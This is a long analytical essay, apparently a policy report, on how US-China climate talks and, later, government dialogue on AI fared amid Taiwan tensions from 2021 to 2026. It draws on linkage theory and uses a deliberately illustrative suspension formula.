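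The first three steps are hard to dispute, and Chinese officials mostly didn't. The last step is weaker, because a government can refuse to attend a meeting about climate action even if nobody owes anything for the action itself. Kerry also did most of the asking, which made the meetings look rather like a favour that China could refuse. The Asia Society notes that his second condition for working with China was that it do more to cut emissions within the decade, and he went to Tianjin in September 2021 hoping to persuade it to move away from coal. Li Shuo of Greenpeace told CNN that Beijing resented this because the United States was "not doing enough domestically".

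Kerry replied to Chinese leaders in Tianjin that climate is "not ideological, not partisan, and not a geostrategic weapon" (Stanway, 2021, *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*). In the same article, Alex Wang, a professor at UCLA, said that Chinese leaders had long claimed to act on climate because it benefited China and the world, not because of outside pressure. If so, he said, tension with Washington "should not slow Chinese climate action". He seems to have been right, since there is little sign that the freeze slowed China's domestic policy. But his point also weakens the case for the talks, because China loses less by walking out of them if it is cutting emissions for its own reasons.

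### Wang Yi's oasis

The foreign ministry's first answer to Kerry used a greenhouse where Wang Yi later used an oasis. Asked about Kerry's "never be traded" remark, Zhao Lijian said that cooperation in particular areas was "unlike flowers that can bloom in a greenhouse despite winter chill" (Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on January 28, 2021* (2021)). Nobody should expect China's support, he added, while blatantly interfering in its domestic affairs. In April Wang Yi named the disputes he had in mind. The United States could not keep challenging China over Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, he said, and expect cooperation "on issues it cares about". The quotation appears in a Foreign Affairs exchange reposted as Rawabet Center's *Can America Trust China to Fight Climate Change?*

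Wang gave the fullest version of this argument on 1 September 2021, speaking by video link to Kerry, who was in Tianjin. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said relations had worsened sharply, mainly because Washington had wrongly decided that China was a threat, and that it was therefore up to Washington to repair them. He referred Kerry to China's "two lists" of complaints and its "three bottom lines", which concern its political system, its development and its territory. He turned to climate only after this, agreeing that cooperation served both countries and "all mankind". He said the United States wanted climate to be an oasis in the relationship, but with deserts all around it, "sooner or later, the 'oasis' will be desertified".

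The next day Yang Jiechi, the party's senior foreign policy official, also blamed American interference in China's internal affairs (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Yang Jiechi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry*, 2021). Vice-Premier Han Zheng was gentler, stressing trust and asking both sides to focus on carrying out the Shanghai statement (Xinhua, *Vice-premier meets US climate envoy via video link*, 2021).

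Wang's metaphor can be read as a forecast or a threat. As a forecast, it means that hostility gradually wears cooperation down, because officials find it politically harder to deal with a rival and stop believing its promises. That is plausible and fits the long quiet spells of 2023 fairly well. But the freeze itself came suddenly, eight days after Biden and Xi had told their teams to work together on climate. Beijing chose to impose it, and the metaphor makes that choice sound like a natural process.

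The forecast also held up poorly in the short run. Xie and Kerry announced the Glasgow declaration ten weeks after Wang's warning, although Washington had met few of his conditions. China also signed the audit agreement with an American regulator in the same month that it suspended the climate talks, which is hard to explain if bad relations must ruin all cooperation.

Chinese commentators defended the suspension with a more general claim about trust. In *China suspends climate talks with US* (Hou, 2022), an unnamed expert at an international non-profit organisation called political trust "a fundamental premise" of cooperation and found it "unimaginable" that two countries could still cooperate after becoming enemies. This claim is too strong, because governments that distrust each other can still make agreements that each can check. The audit agreement, for example, was mostly about letting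 American inspectors check for themselves.

In *Suspension of climate change dialogue seen as nation's understandable reaction* (Hou, 2022), the same expert also thought climate could play a key part in getting cooperation back on track if Washington stopped provoking China. By Beijing's account, Kerry had made a similar point in Tianjin, telling Wang that working together on climate could create opportunities to deal with the other difficulties. On this view, climate cooperation can help build trust as well as depend on it. The climate talks resumed a year before the military and counternarcotics channels, which supports this view a little but doesn't show that the talks helped the other channels return.

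### The American critics

Like Beijing, Kerry's critics at home doubted that climate could be kept apart from other disputes, but their reason was that his enthusiasm for the talks would give China power over the United States. Thomas Wright made this case before Biden took office, in *The risk of John Kerry following his own China policy*. He reported that Kerry saw climate as by far the most important issue between the two countries. Wright thought China would probably agree to put it at the centre of the relationship, then suggest that it could keep its promises only if tensions eased elsewhere. A former Obama official told him that China constantly looks for leverage and that Kerry would deliver it "in a wheelbarrow right to their front door every day".

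Wright proposed keeping climate talks separate from other issues, as Kerry also publicly urged a few weeks later. Wright warned that linking the issues could give Beijing "an incentive to withhold cooperation on climate" until it got concessions elsewhere. He and Kerry agreed on the goal, but Wright didn't trust Kerry to keep to it.

The Wall Street Journal's *John Kerry’s Climate Kowtow* (2021), an editorial on the Shanghai visit, objected that an early trip devoted only to climate signalled to Beijing that climate outranked every other subject. It also claimed that China was happy to talk about climate if that meant avoiding Taiwan, Hong Kong or Xinjiang. That second claim is hard to reconcile with Beijing's decision to give up the climate talks in August 2022, when Taiwan was the main subject and a distraction would have been most useful.

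Andrew Erickson and Gabriel Collins went further in *Competition with China Can Save the Planet* (2021). They argued that countries seeking cooperation with China are "supplicants" who must make concessions first and may get nothing back. They thought such concessions had already begun. In a February 2021 call with Han, the European Union's climate chief, Frans Timmermans, reportedly avoided both human rights and the EU's planned carbon border tax. Erickson and Collins predicted that China would demand more, perhaps that countries stop challenging it in the South China Sea. The Wilson Center's *Defanging Great Power Competition* gave the same example of what the West might concede in its urgency about climate.

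The critics were partly right about leverage, since Washington's open attachment to the talks made them a good target. But Beijing seems to have used that leverage to punish Washington, and there is little evidence that it got anything in return. The ministry set no conditions for resuming the talks, and when they resumed, there was no new American concession on Taiwan in the public record. Washington may still have made a private concession, or censored itself in the way Erickson and Collins saw in Timmermans, which would leave few traces.

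### Would competition cut emissions better?

Erickson and Collins wanted the United States to stop courting China and build a coalition of mostly rich industrial countries that would tax imports based on the carbon emitted in making them. *China's Climate Cooperation Smokescreen* (Collins and Erickson 2021), their longer report, explains why they expected this to work. China's economic growth depends heavily on coal, and the Communist Party's legitimacy depends on growth. A tax on carbon-heavy exports would threaten both, so Beijing would have to cut emissions or come to the coalition with credible promises. The tax would also help American manufacturers who compete with coal-fired Chinese factories.

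Sam Geall, Rebecca Peters and Byford Tsang answered them in the Foreign Affairs exchange. At the 2009 Copenhagen summit, they wrote, Western governments assumed they could push China into a last-minute deal, and years of recriminations followed. They also thought confrontation would lose the support of poorer countries, since the United States and Europe had produced almost half of all carbon dioxide emitted since 1850 and China 12 percent. Inside China, they said, officials were already fighting each other over coal. In January 2021 the central environmental inspectors had publicly criticised the National Energy Administration for failing to bring coal power into line with national guidelines.

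Outside pressure could weaken the reformers in such a fight. The Quincy Institute's *Sanctions are no climate fix* (2020) warned that such pressure was more likely to unite the party leadership, state energy companies and coal-dependent local governments. Erickson and Collins instead expected it to "empower sidelined reformers". Neither side offers much evidence on how Chinese ministries respond.

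Other writers imagined a more constructive competition. Scott Moore hoped for "a race to the top" in clean energy and climate finance, as part of wider talks among many countries. In *The rewards of rivalry*, Colgan and Miller (2022) saw the United States and China as leaders of rival hierarchies of states, and thought their rivalry could spur climate progress.

The coalition tax was never tried in the form its proponents suggested, so the record doesn't show whether it would have worked. In their reply to Geall and his colleagues, they calculated that replacing a tenth of China's coal power with renewables could require almost as much new wind capacity as China had ever built, or more than one and a half times its solar capacity. They thought "only true leverage" could make Beijing attempt it. China's very rapid building of renewables in 2023, without any such coalition to force it, counts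 against that claim. Industrial ambition, a form of competition, probably had a lot to do with that growth, so the period supports Moore's race to the top more than it supports the tax.

Erickson and Collins saw that Washington needed support from both American parties to remain a reliable leader on climate, and they argued that a competitive policy could help secure it. The channel Kerry built lacked that support and closed when the other party won the presidency.

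### What linkage theory adds

Arthur Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, describes linkage as making one state's conduct contingent on another's. That normally implies an offer to change one's own conduct if the other state changes its conduct. China's suspension lacked such an offer. It was a response to Pelosi's visit, which nobody could undo, and the ministry named nothing that Washington could do to end the suspension.

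In *Why Collaborate?*, Ernst Haas (1980) distinguishes between tactical and substantive linkage, citing the political scientist Kenneth Oye. A government links issues tactically when it joins unrelated issues only for bargaining advantage. Haas mentions a plan from the 1970s to stabilise the prices of many raw materials together. In one scholar's view, the plan's supporters had bundled the materials only to keep a diverse group of developing countries united. A linkage is substantive when negotiators come to believe that the issues affect each other, so that they can't reach their goals on one without dealing with the other.

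Taiwan and methane are a clear case of tactical linkage, because the island's status does not affect how much gas leaks from a coal mine. Beijing tries to make the link substantive by claiming that all cooperation rests on a "political foundation", the one-China principle. But cooperation depends on that principle mainly because Beijing makes it a condition. If China had not suspended the climate talks in August 2022, they would have continued much as before.

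Haas's theory concerns how growing knowledge changes what governments regard as a single issue, and it suggests that Kerry would struggle to keep climate separate from other issues. As governments learn more about cutting emissions, they find it connected to more subjects, including trade, minerals, farming and industrial subsidies. Pershing could leave forced labour out of the climate talks, but American sanctions on solar companies over forced-labour allegations still affected the supply of solar panels. Climate was therefore never likely to stay separate from trade, even if it could perhaps be kept separate from Taiwan.

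James Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, asks what happens when negotiators add an issue to their talks or take one away. Much depends on the zone of possible agreement, meaning the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. He finds that an added issue can do three quite different things:

- It can create or enlarge the zone, if each side cares more about a different issue and they can trade. China might accept stricter methane targets in return for easier access to American technology.
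- It can let the stronger side use its power for a one-sided gain.
- It can shrink the zone or destroy it. If China made a methane deal conditional on an end to American arms sales to Taiwan, nothing it could offer on methane would be worth that to Washington.

Kerry was trying to keep other issues out of the climate talks to protect the small range of agreements that both sides could already accept. This made sense for Taiwan, because neither side could give the other what it wanted there. But his promise never to trade climate for anything else also ruled out package deals that might have widened that range, though Congress would probably have rejected most of them.

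The carbon tax is itself a linkage, because it makes access to Western markets depend on emissions. In Rice University's *Climate progress requires competition, not cooperation, with China*, Collins and Erickson insist that Washington must not let Beijing "link or leverage" climate and power politics, but their own plan links climate and trade. Linkage has some support in theory. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2003) studies it as a way to increase cooperation where countries are strongly tempted to free-ride, or benefit from others' efforts without contributing. The paper finds that linkage may help, but that it is far from obvious when countries would choose it. Unlike the link between Taiwan and methane, the link between steel and the carbon emitted in making it is substantive in Haas's sense.

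*Power and interdependence* (Keohane and Nye, 2012), first published in 1977, explains why some states can link issues more successfully than others. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argue that when two countries depend on each other unequally, the less dependent one has a source of power. They also describe an ideal type called complex interdependence, in which governments and societies deal with each other through many channels, no issue permanently outranks the rest, and governments do not use force against each other. Under those conditions, even a strong state finds it hard to turn its strength on one issue into gains on another.

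Relations between the United States and China meet only the first condition. The two governments had dozens of channels in 2022, but both armed forces plan for a war over Taiwan, and Xi ranks the island as the "first red line". That ranking helps to explain why China was willing to interrupt climate talks over Taiwan, while neither government would have changed its Taiwan policy to save the talks.

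### A shared outcome and an unshared meeting

Kerry's argument depends heavily on the atmosphere being a global commons, which economists distinguish from a global public good. It is hard to keep countries from using either, but one country's use of a commons leaves less for the rest, which isn't true of a public good. The atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide is a commons, since every tonne emitted uses some of it up. Brazil's enjoyment of a stable climate does not reduce Kenya's, so a stable climate is a public good.

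Even when all countries want the same outcome, each is tempted to take too much from a commons, or to contribute too little to a public good and rely on others to contribute. Haas doubted that the theory of collective goods helped much to explain how states manage the global commons, and cited a well-known argument that it predicts no collaboration at all. The US–China channel is some evidence for his doubts, because the two largest emitters did collaborate for years. But the theory does explain why a common interest wasn't enough to protect their meetings.

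Only two governments attend a bilateral meeting, and either can exclude the other by staying at home, so the meeting is neither a commons nor a public good. Much of what the two governments get from it is private, such as prestige before a UN summit, early knowledge of the other's position and technical help. But its benefit to the climate is shared with the whole world. Suppose, for illustration, that China cancels a round of talks that would have prevented $60 million of climate damage, spread evenly over the world's people. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so it would bear about $10 million of the damage. Other countries would bear the other $50 million, while China would get the full value of its protest.

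Kerry's complaint that China's suspension of climate talks "punishes the world" was largely correct, and that is also why China lost little by suspending them. A government that cancels a meeting bears less of the harm when the harm is spread more widely.

### A rule for suspending talks

These points suggest a simple rule. A government suspends a channel when the value of the signal is greater than its own loss. The signal is worth more when the other side is more attached to the channel, and when the grievance is more serious. In symbols, the government suspends if

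g × A > L

where A is the other side's attachment to the channel, L is the suspending government's own loss, and g is the seriousness of the grievance. All the numbers below are illustrative. A and L are on a scale from 0 to 10, and g is 1 for Pelosi's visit.

The climate talks get an A of 8, because Biden and Kerry had publicly made them a priority. China's loss is 3. It gave up some technical help and prestige, but its domestic policies continued and most of the working group's expected agenda had come from the Americans. With g at 1, the signal is worth 8, which is more than the loss, so China suspends the talks. Audit inspections get an A of 5, because American regulators and investors wanted them badly but presidents seldom mentioned them. China's loss is 9, because about 200 companies risked a trading ban. The signal is worth 5, which is less than the loss, so China keeps cooperating.

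The military meetings and the arms control talks are harder to score. Washington valued both highly, so A is 8 for the first and 6 for the second. China restored the military meetings a year after the climate talks, which suggests that its loss from cancelling them was low, say 2. If it had valued them for preventing accidents as much as an outsider might expect, its loss would have been perhaps 6. It would still have cancelled them in August 2022, since 8 is more than 6, but as its anger faded it should have restored them before the climate talks. Beijing may even see some use in the danger of accidents, if it discourages American ships and aircraft from operating close to China. The arms control talks had produced nothing China wanted, so its loss there is 1.

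The table applies these scores at four moments. Each cell gives the signal's value, China's loss and the result, in that order. The values of g after 2022 were chosen to fit what happened.

| Moment | g | Arms control | Military meetings | Climate talks | Audit inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022, Pelosi's visit | 1 | 6 > 1, closed | 8 > 2, closed | 8 > 3, closed | 5 < 9, open |
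| Just after the Bali summit of November 2022 | 0.3 | 1.8 > 1, closed | 2.4 > 2, closed | 2.4 < 3, open | 1.5 < 9, open |
| November 2023, around Woodside | 0.15 | 0.9 < 1, open | 1.2 < 2, open | 1.2 < 3, open | 0.75 < 9, open |
| July 2024, after arms sales | 0.2 | 1.2 > 1, closed | 1.6 < 2, open | 1.6 < 3, open | 1 < 9, open |

The fit alone is not impressive, because anyone free to choose this many numbers could produce it. The important part is the ranking of the channels. Dividing L by A gives the level of grievance at which each channel closes: about 0.17 for arms control, 0.25 for the military meetings, 0.38 for climate and 1.8 for audits. As long as those values stay fixed, China should never close a channel with a higher threshold while leaving one with a lower threshold open. One earlier case supports part of the ranking. In 2010 Beijing broke off military contacts over an arms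 sale, and Robert Gates complained that these were the only area it was holding hostage.

The rule also makes the American critics' point more precise. Kerry raised A whenever he called the talks essential, but he could hardly have lowered A much without giving up the reason for having an envoy. It was more practical to protect the talks by raising L, which meant giving China more that it would lose if they stopped.

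### Where the rule fails

The seriousness of a grievance is very hard to measure in advance. The arms package of December 2025 was the largest ever, yet the two militaries kept meeting. The rule fits this case only if Beijing was less angry than the size of the package suggests, or had more to lose because Trump was still holding back a second package. Either may be true, but a rule that can be made to fit any result afterwards doesn't predict much.

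The rule also leaves out domestic pressure. A government may cut off talks because its own public or party expects it to, whether or not the other side cares. Xi was preparing for a Communist Party congress in October 2022 that would give him a third term, and a mild response to Pelosi's visit could have embarrassed him. Washington was under similar pressure in February 2023, when it postponed Blinken's trip over the balloon, although it had wanted the trip. One could add a term for domestic benefit to the left side of the formula, but then the formula would fit almost any suspension.

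Outrage is a different problem, because an angry leader may not weigh the consequences at all. China's eight countermeasures spared trade, which suggests that the government was still weighing them. But calm officials may have drawn up the list after an angry leader demanded one.

Zhang Jianyu, who heads a Chinese institute on green development, told Hou that putting climate on the list with military and judicial talks showed that Beijing regarded it as one of the "cornerstones" of cooperation with the United States. If he is right, China was partly showing how much it was willing to give up. A protest is more convincing when it hurts the protester, so a larger loss might, up to a point, make suspending talks more attractive, whereas the rule treats every loss as a reason not to suspend them.

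The American exit in 2025 is the formula's clearest failure. The new administration left because it saw no value in the climate talks, not to protest anything China had done, and China's attachment to the talks had no visible role in the decision. The formula gives the right answer if L is zero or negative, but the signal, which is supposed to drive the decision, plays no part.

### Insulation that depends on the leaders

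China suspended the climate talks over Taiwan in August 2022, although the two presidents had endorsed them the week before, the envoys were friends, and the next UN summit was three months away. None of this delayed the suspension by even a few days, which suggests that a shared danger is not enough on its own to protect talks from the dispute.

The talks fared better after Bali, surviving McCarthy's meeting with Tsai, Lai's stop in the United States and the tensions of 2024. This may be partly because none of these events was as provocative as Pelosi's trip. But the leaders had also given China more to lose by suspending any channel. Once Xi wanted a calmer relationship and a successful summit, closing one channel could damage the rest. That would help explain why so many channels came back within days of the two presidents' meetings.

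In August 2022, too, both sides were planning a summit, with the presidents due to meet in Bali. Beijing evidently judged that Washington wanted the meeting enough to go ahead anyway, and Washington did.

Beijing never agreed in principle to keep climate talks apart from the Taiwan dispute, even while it did so in practice. Wang Yi repeated his objection to Kerry in July 2023, after the talks had resumed. China still claimed the right to suspend the talks over Taiwan but was choosing not to use it. No House Speaker visited Taipei between the Bali summit and the end of Biden's term, so Xi never had to decide whether to suspend them again over such a visit.

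## How have US–China talks on AI fared under Taiwan tensions since 2023?

The United States and China first agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, the day after they released the Sunnylands Statement. By early December 2026 only two rounds had definitely taken place, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one in New York in September 2026. The two presidents announced something about AI at five of their meetings in those three years. The table lists these steps alongside the main events over Taiwan.

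| Date | AI talks | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside: Biden and Xi agree to open government talks | Xi asks Washington to stop arming the island |
| 14 May 2024 | First round, in Geneva | Lai takes office six days later, and China holds exercises that week |
| November 2024 | Lima: the presidents agree that humans must control nuclear weapons | China held a one-day exercise the month before |
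| December 2025 | None under way | US announces an $11 billion arms package; China responds with sanctions and exercises |
| February 2026 | None under way | Beijing reportedly threatens to cancel Trump's visit over a further package |
| May 2026 | Beijing: Trump and Xi agree to hold government talks | Trump leaves the further package, worth $14 billion, undecided |
| 20 September 2026 | First round under Trump, in New York | Package undecided; Beijing has reportedly threatened to call off the coming summit |
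| 25–26 September 2026 | Both governments announce a regular dialogue and an incident channel | Package undecided |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen: the presidents discuss human control of military AI | Package undecided |
| 27 November 2026 | Reported date of the next round | Package undecided |

### Geneva, and the second round that never came

The Woodside agreement contained very little detail. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) announced it without giving a subject, a date or a lead agency. The two governments took six months to arrange a meeting.

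The Geneva round was a meeting of diplomats and security officials. The White House and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. The two governments issued no joint statement, and their separate accounts suggest that they came to discuss different things. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

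Both governments had known for months that Lai would take office on 20 May, but neither postponed the meeting. This is mild evidence that Beijing was willing to keep AI talks separate from tensions over Taiwan. The evidence is only mild because the inauguration was not a US action, and because the climate working group had also met, in Washington, the week before.

A second round still seemed possible in August 2024, when Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing and China's account of his talks mentioned holding one at a suitable time. It never took place under Biden. Neither government seems to have blamed Taiwan for this, although Beijing had blamed US arms sales to Taiwan when it suspended nuclear talks in July 2024. Simpler explanations are that neither side had been willing in Geneva to discuss what the other most wanted to discuss, and that Biden's term was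 running out. After Trump won the November election, Beijing had little reason to negotiate details with officials who were about to leave.

Biden and Xi reached one more agreement when they met in Lima that month. They agreed that humans must make the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports. The official nuclear talks were still on hold, but the grievance over arms sales apparently did not stop Xi from agreeing to a principle about nuclear weapons. The agreement covered only that principle and committed neither side to another meeting. Beijing could accept it without giving up anything it was withholding from the arms control talks.

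### December 2025: a record arms sale with no AI talks to suspend

The United States and China had no official AI dialogue for Beijing to cut off when the Trump administration announced its $11 billion arms package for Taiwan in December 2025. The package included HIMARS rocket launchers, howitzers, anti-tank missiles and attack drones, according to Origo's *Trump miatt robbant ki botrány Kínában, minden borulhat* (2026). China imposed sanctions on 20 American defence companies and held exercises around the island at the end of the month.

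Washington was meanwhile preparing another package, this time mostly of air defence weapons such as Patriot and NASAMS missiles. Xi raised it with Trump by phone on 4 February 2026. In public, China's foreign ministry said only that he had urged prudence. The Financial Times then reported, from unnamed sources, that Beijing had threatened to cancel Trump's visit to China, expected in April, if the sale went ahead. Some of its sources valued the package at $20 billion. But two American officials thought Beijing was bluffing, according to Minval Politika's summary of the report, *Пекин пригрозил отменить визит Трампа в Пекин*.

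Nobody found out whether they were right, because Trump had not decided on the package when he travelled to Beijing in May. Later reports value the package at $14 billion.

### Beijing, May 2026

Five months after the $11 billion arms package, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed this on 19 May and said the two countries, as "leading AI powers", needed to work together on governing the technology (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

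At that summit, Xi told Trump that Taiwan was the most important question between their countries and that mishandling it would put relations "in great jeopardy", according to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026), a Hindustan Times article. Trump said afterwards that he had not decided on the $14 billion package. On 20 May he told reporters that he would speak to Lai. No sitting American president had spoken to a leader of Taiwan since Washington recognised Beijing.

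The next day the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that Beijing was holding up a visit by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official. Colby had discussed coming to Beijing in the summer, and China had signalled that it could not approve the trip until Trump decided what to do about the arms package. Reuters, whose summary of the report appears in the Straits Times' *Pentagon official’s Beijing visit in doubt over $17.9 billion US arms package*, could not immediately verify it.

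If the report is accurate, Beijing confirmed new talks on AI and made a defence visit conditional on arms sales in the same week. That is the best single piece of evidence that China treats AI talks and military contacts differently. It also fits China's habit of targeting military contacts first to protest arms sales. However, Beijing gave up nothing by agreeing to future AI talks, since nobody had set a date.

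The talks then took four months to arrange, and Trump came under pressure at home over both AI and Taiwan. In July, former American officials argued that AI safety talks would serve US security by giving Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In August, hawks in Washington pressed Trump to approve the Taiwan arms package before Xi's visit in September. Observers quoted in The Star's *US hawks push Trump on multibillion-dollar Taiwan arms deal* (2026) thought he might be "miscalculating" if he tried to use the package to pressure Beijing.

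### Did Beijing threaten to call off the September summit?

By the time Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, it was widely reported that China had threatened to call off the meeting if Trump approved the sale. The claim originated in a 12 September report by Kyodo, a Japanese news agency, which cited several unnamed sources familiar with US–China relations. The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026) carried the story the same day.

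An important weakness in the sourcing is that "familiar with bilateral ties" could describe a Chinese official, an American official or a well-connected third party, each with a different reason to talk. Beijing might have wanted to frighten Trump out of the sale, while an American who supported the sale might have wanted to show that Trump was giving in to blackmail. Neither government confirmed the threat on the record in these reports.

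Eleven days after Kyodo's report, *Arms, chips and communiqués* said that Beijing "is believed to have warned Washington" about the summit. It named no source and dated the warning to the previous week, which was too late. The article adds no evidence to Kyodo's report, though a reader who saw both might count them as two confirmations.

Still, the threat is quite plausible. The Financial Times had reported a very similar one in February, about Trump's visit to Beijing, and its account of Colby's blocked trip describes the same method on a smaller scale. The reports came from two news organisations over seven months, but all depend on anonymous sources and none shows that Beijing would have carried out the threat. The American officials who suspected a bluff in February had a reasonable case, since Xi wanted the meetings too.

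The reported threats targeted the leaders' meetings, not AI, but all five announcements on AI since 2023 came out of such meetings. If Beijing had cancelled the September summit, the new AI dialogue would probably have been lost too, even if no Chinese official had wanted to stop talking about AI.

### New York: AI joins the trade talks

The first round of AI talks under Trump took place on Sunday 20 September 2026, four days before the summit. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American team. They met to discuss trade, and AI was added to the agenda. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence at the end.

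China's commerce ministry gave the New York talks on AI more weight. Its spokesman, He Yadong, said on 24 September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI, within the eighth round of their trade consultations (ifeng's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026)). This isn't literally true, because the two sides had already discussed AI in Geneva, so he presumably meant the first under the trade mechanism. The wording still suggests that Beijing saw the New York talks as a new start. They were run by the officials responsible for tariffs and export licences, instead of the diplomats who had run the Geneva round.

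That move could matter a lot if there is another crisis over Taiwan. In August 2022 China cut off military, legal and climate contacts with Washington, but not economic talks. The AI dialogue is now part of the channel with the best record of surviving such crises. But the move also places the dialogue alongside disputes over chips and tariffs, which can easily spread to it.

### What the two governments announced

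The White House published the results of the summit on Friday 25 September. The two countries agreed to set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and to open a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing confirmed both the next day, as part of an eight-point consensus that also covered tariffs and a new trade council.

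Trump called the technology super intelligence instead of artificial intelligence, and wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" but kept saying AI (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). The difference seems harmless, since the two governments agree on what they set up.

The two governments have said much less about how the incident channel will work. In talks before the summit, the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. It is also unclear what each government would have to tell the other. If an American laboratory lost control of a model for a day and the model did no damage in China, Washington could report this or keep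 quiet without breaching the published terms.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. This seems right, because an official who receives a warning has to judge quickly whether it is honest, and this will be harder if the two sides have never used the channel for anything routine.

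The administration also set limits on the dialogue almost at once. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Before the second meeting, Washington was offering to exchange information but had already ruled out going much further.

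### Shenzhen, and the round set for 27 November

Bessent described plans for that meeting in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and for keeping humans in command of them. He said the purpose was to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

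Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI should not run major military operations on its own. Such an agreement would go well beyond the one reached in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons.

It is much less certain that Xi agreed to so much. According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry's account says both countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology under human control. It mentions no limits on military systems. The broader claim therefore rests on Bessent's word, and he gave no details. It is also unclear what human involvement means here. A commander might approve a whole operation and leave the individual strikes to software, or might have to confirm each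 strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The officials were due to meet again eight days later. UDN reported that the two sides had formally confirmed 27 November for the next AI round, and that their teams had been settling the agenda and the list of participants in person and online. The exact date seems to come only from this report, and UDN did not say who confirmed it. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, was still discussing what the dialogue should cover next and gave the date only as November. Abiri suggested that the governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which was close to Bessent's plan.

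It remains unclear whether the round took place. Neither government seems to have published a result by early December. They may have postponed it, since Beijing usually announces such meetings promptly. When a US–China working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, China's commerce ministry announced it the following day (Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*). But the two governments have also met quietly, as they did over nuclear testing earlier in 2026, and a short meeting that produced nothing new could easily have gone unannounced. If they did postpone the round, they missed the deadline they set in September, and there is no sign that either side gave Taiwan as the reason.

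### Has the AI dialogue survived the dispute, or avoided it?

An optimistic reading of this record is that China has come to see AI as worth discussing whatever happens over Taiwan. Officials met in Geneva days before Lai took office. Beijing agreed to new talks in May 2026 although Washington had just made its largest arms sale to Taiwan, and again in September while a larger sale was pending. When Beijing reportedly wanted to punish Washington that spring, it targeted a Pentagon official's visit rather than AI talks.

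The less encouraging reading, which fits the dates better, is that nothing Beijing would see as a major new American provocation has tested the dialogue yet. The $11 billion package came 19 months after the only Geneva round and five months before the agreement to start again, so China had no AI meeting to cancel. Since that agreement in May 2026, Trump has held back the $14 billion package and no Speaker of the House has visited Taipei.

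The May 2026 agreement is the strongest objection to this, because it shows that the December package did not keep Beijing from AI talks for more than a few months. But China also resumed formal climate talks about three months after suspending them over Pelosi's visit. Beijing's willingness to resume talks after a dispute is therefore weak evidence that it would continue them during one.

Washington may also be keeping relations with Xi smooth by delaying an arms package for Taiwan. Trump has called the package a negotiating chip, and if he is holding it back for this reason, the delay also helps protect the AI dialogue. That dialogue is unlikely to be the main thing it protects. China had tariff cuts to offer, and in late November a Chinese airline group bought 50 Boeing aircraft, which helped to meet a pledge from the May summit. Nothing in the public record suggests that Trump delayed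 the weapons for the sake of the AI talks. The delay would still protect them, but they could lose that protection when he approves the sale.

Xi is preparing for a Communist Party congress in 2027 at which he will probably take a fourth term, and The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* describes this as an incentive to keep relations with Washington stable. He was also due to meet Trump again in December, at the G20 summit in Florida. Colby, whose visit Beijing had reportedly blocked in May, said on 1 December that Washington was seeking "strategic stability" and was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). Both leaders were so keen on good relations that almost any channel would have survived the autumn of 2026.

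So the AI dialogue can continue while both presidents manage the Taiwan dispute carefully, but we don't know whether it would continue if the dispute escalated beyond their control.

### Is the delay about industry instead?

Competition over AI itself, rather than tensions over Taiwan, may explain much of the slow progress in the official talks over the past three years. Each government believes that AI will bring economic and military power. Washington wants to keep its lead, and Beijing wants the chips it needs to catch up. Neither is eager to let the other examine its laboratories or influence its rules.

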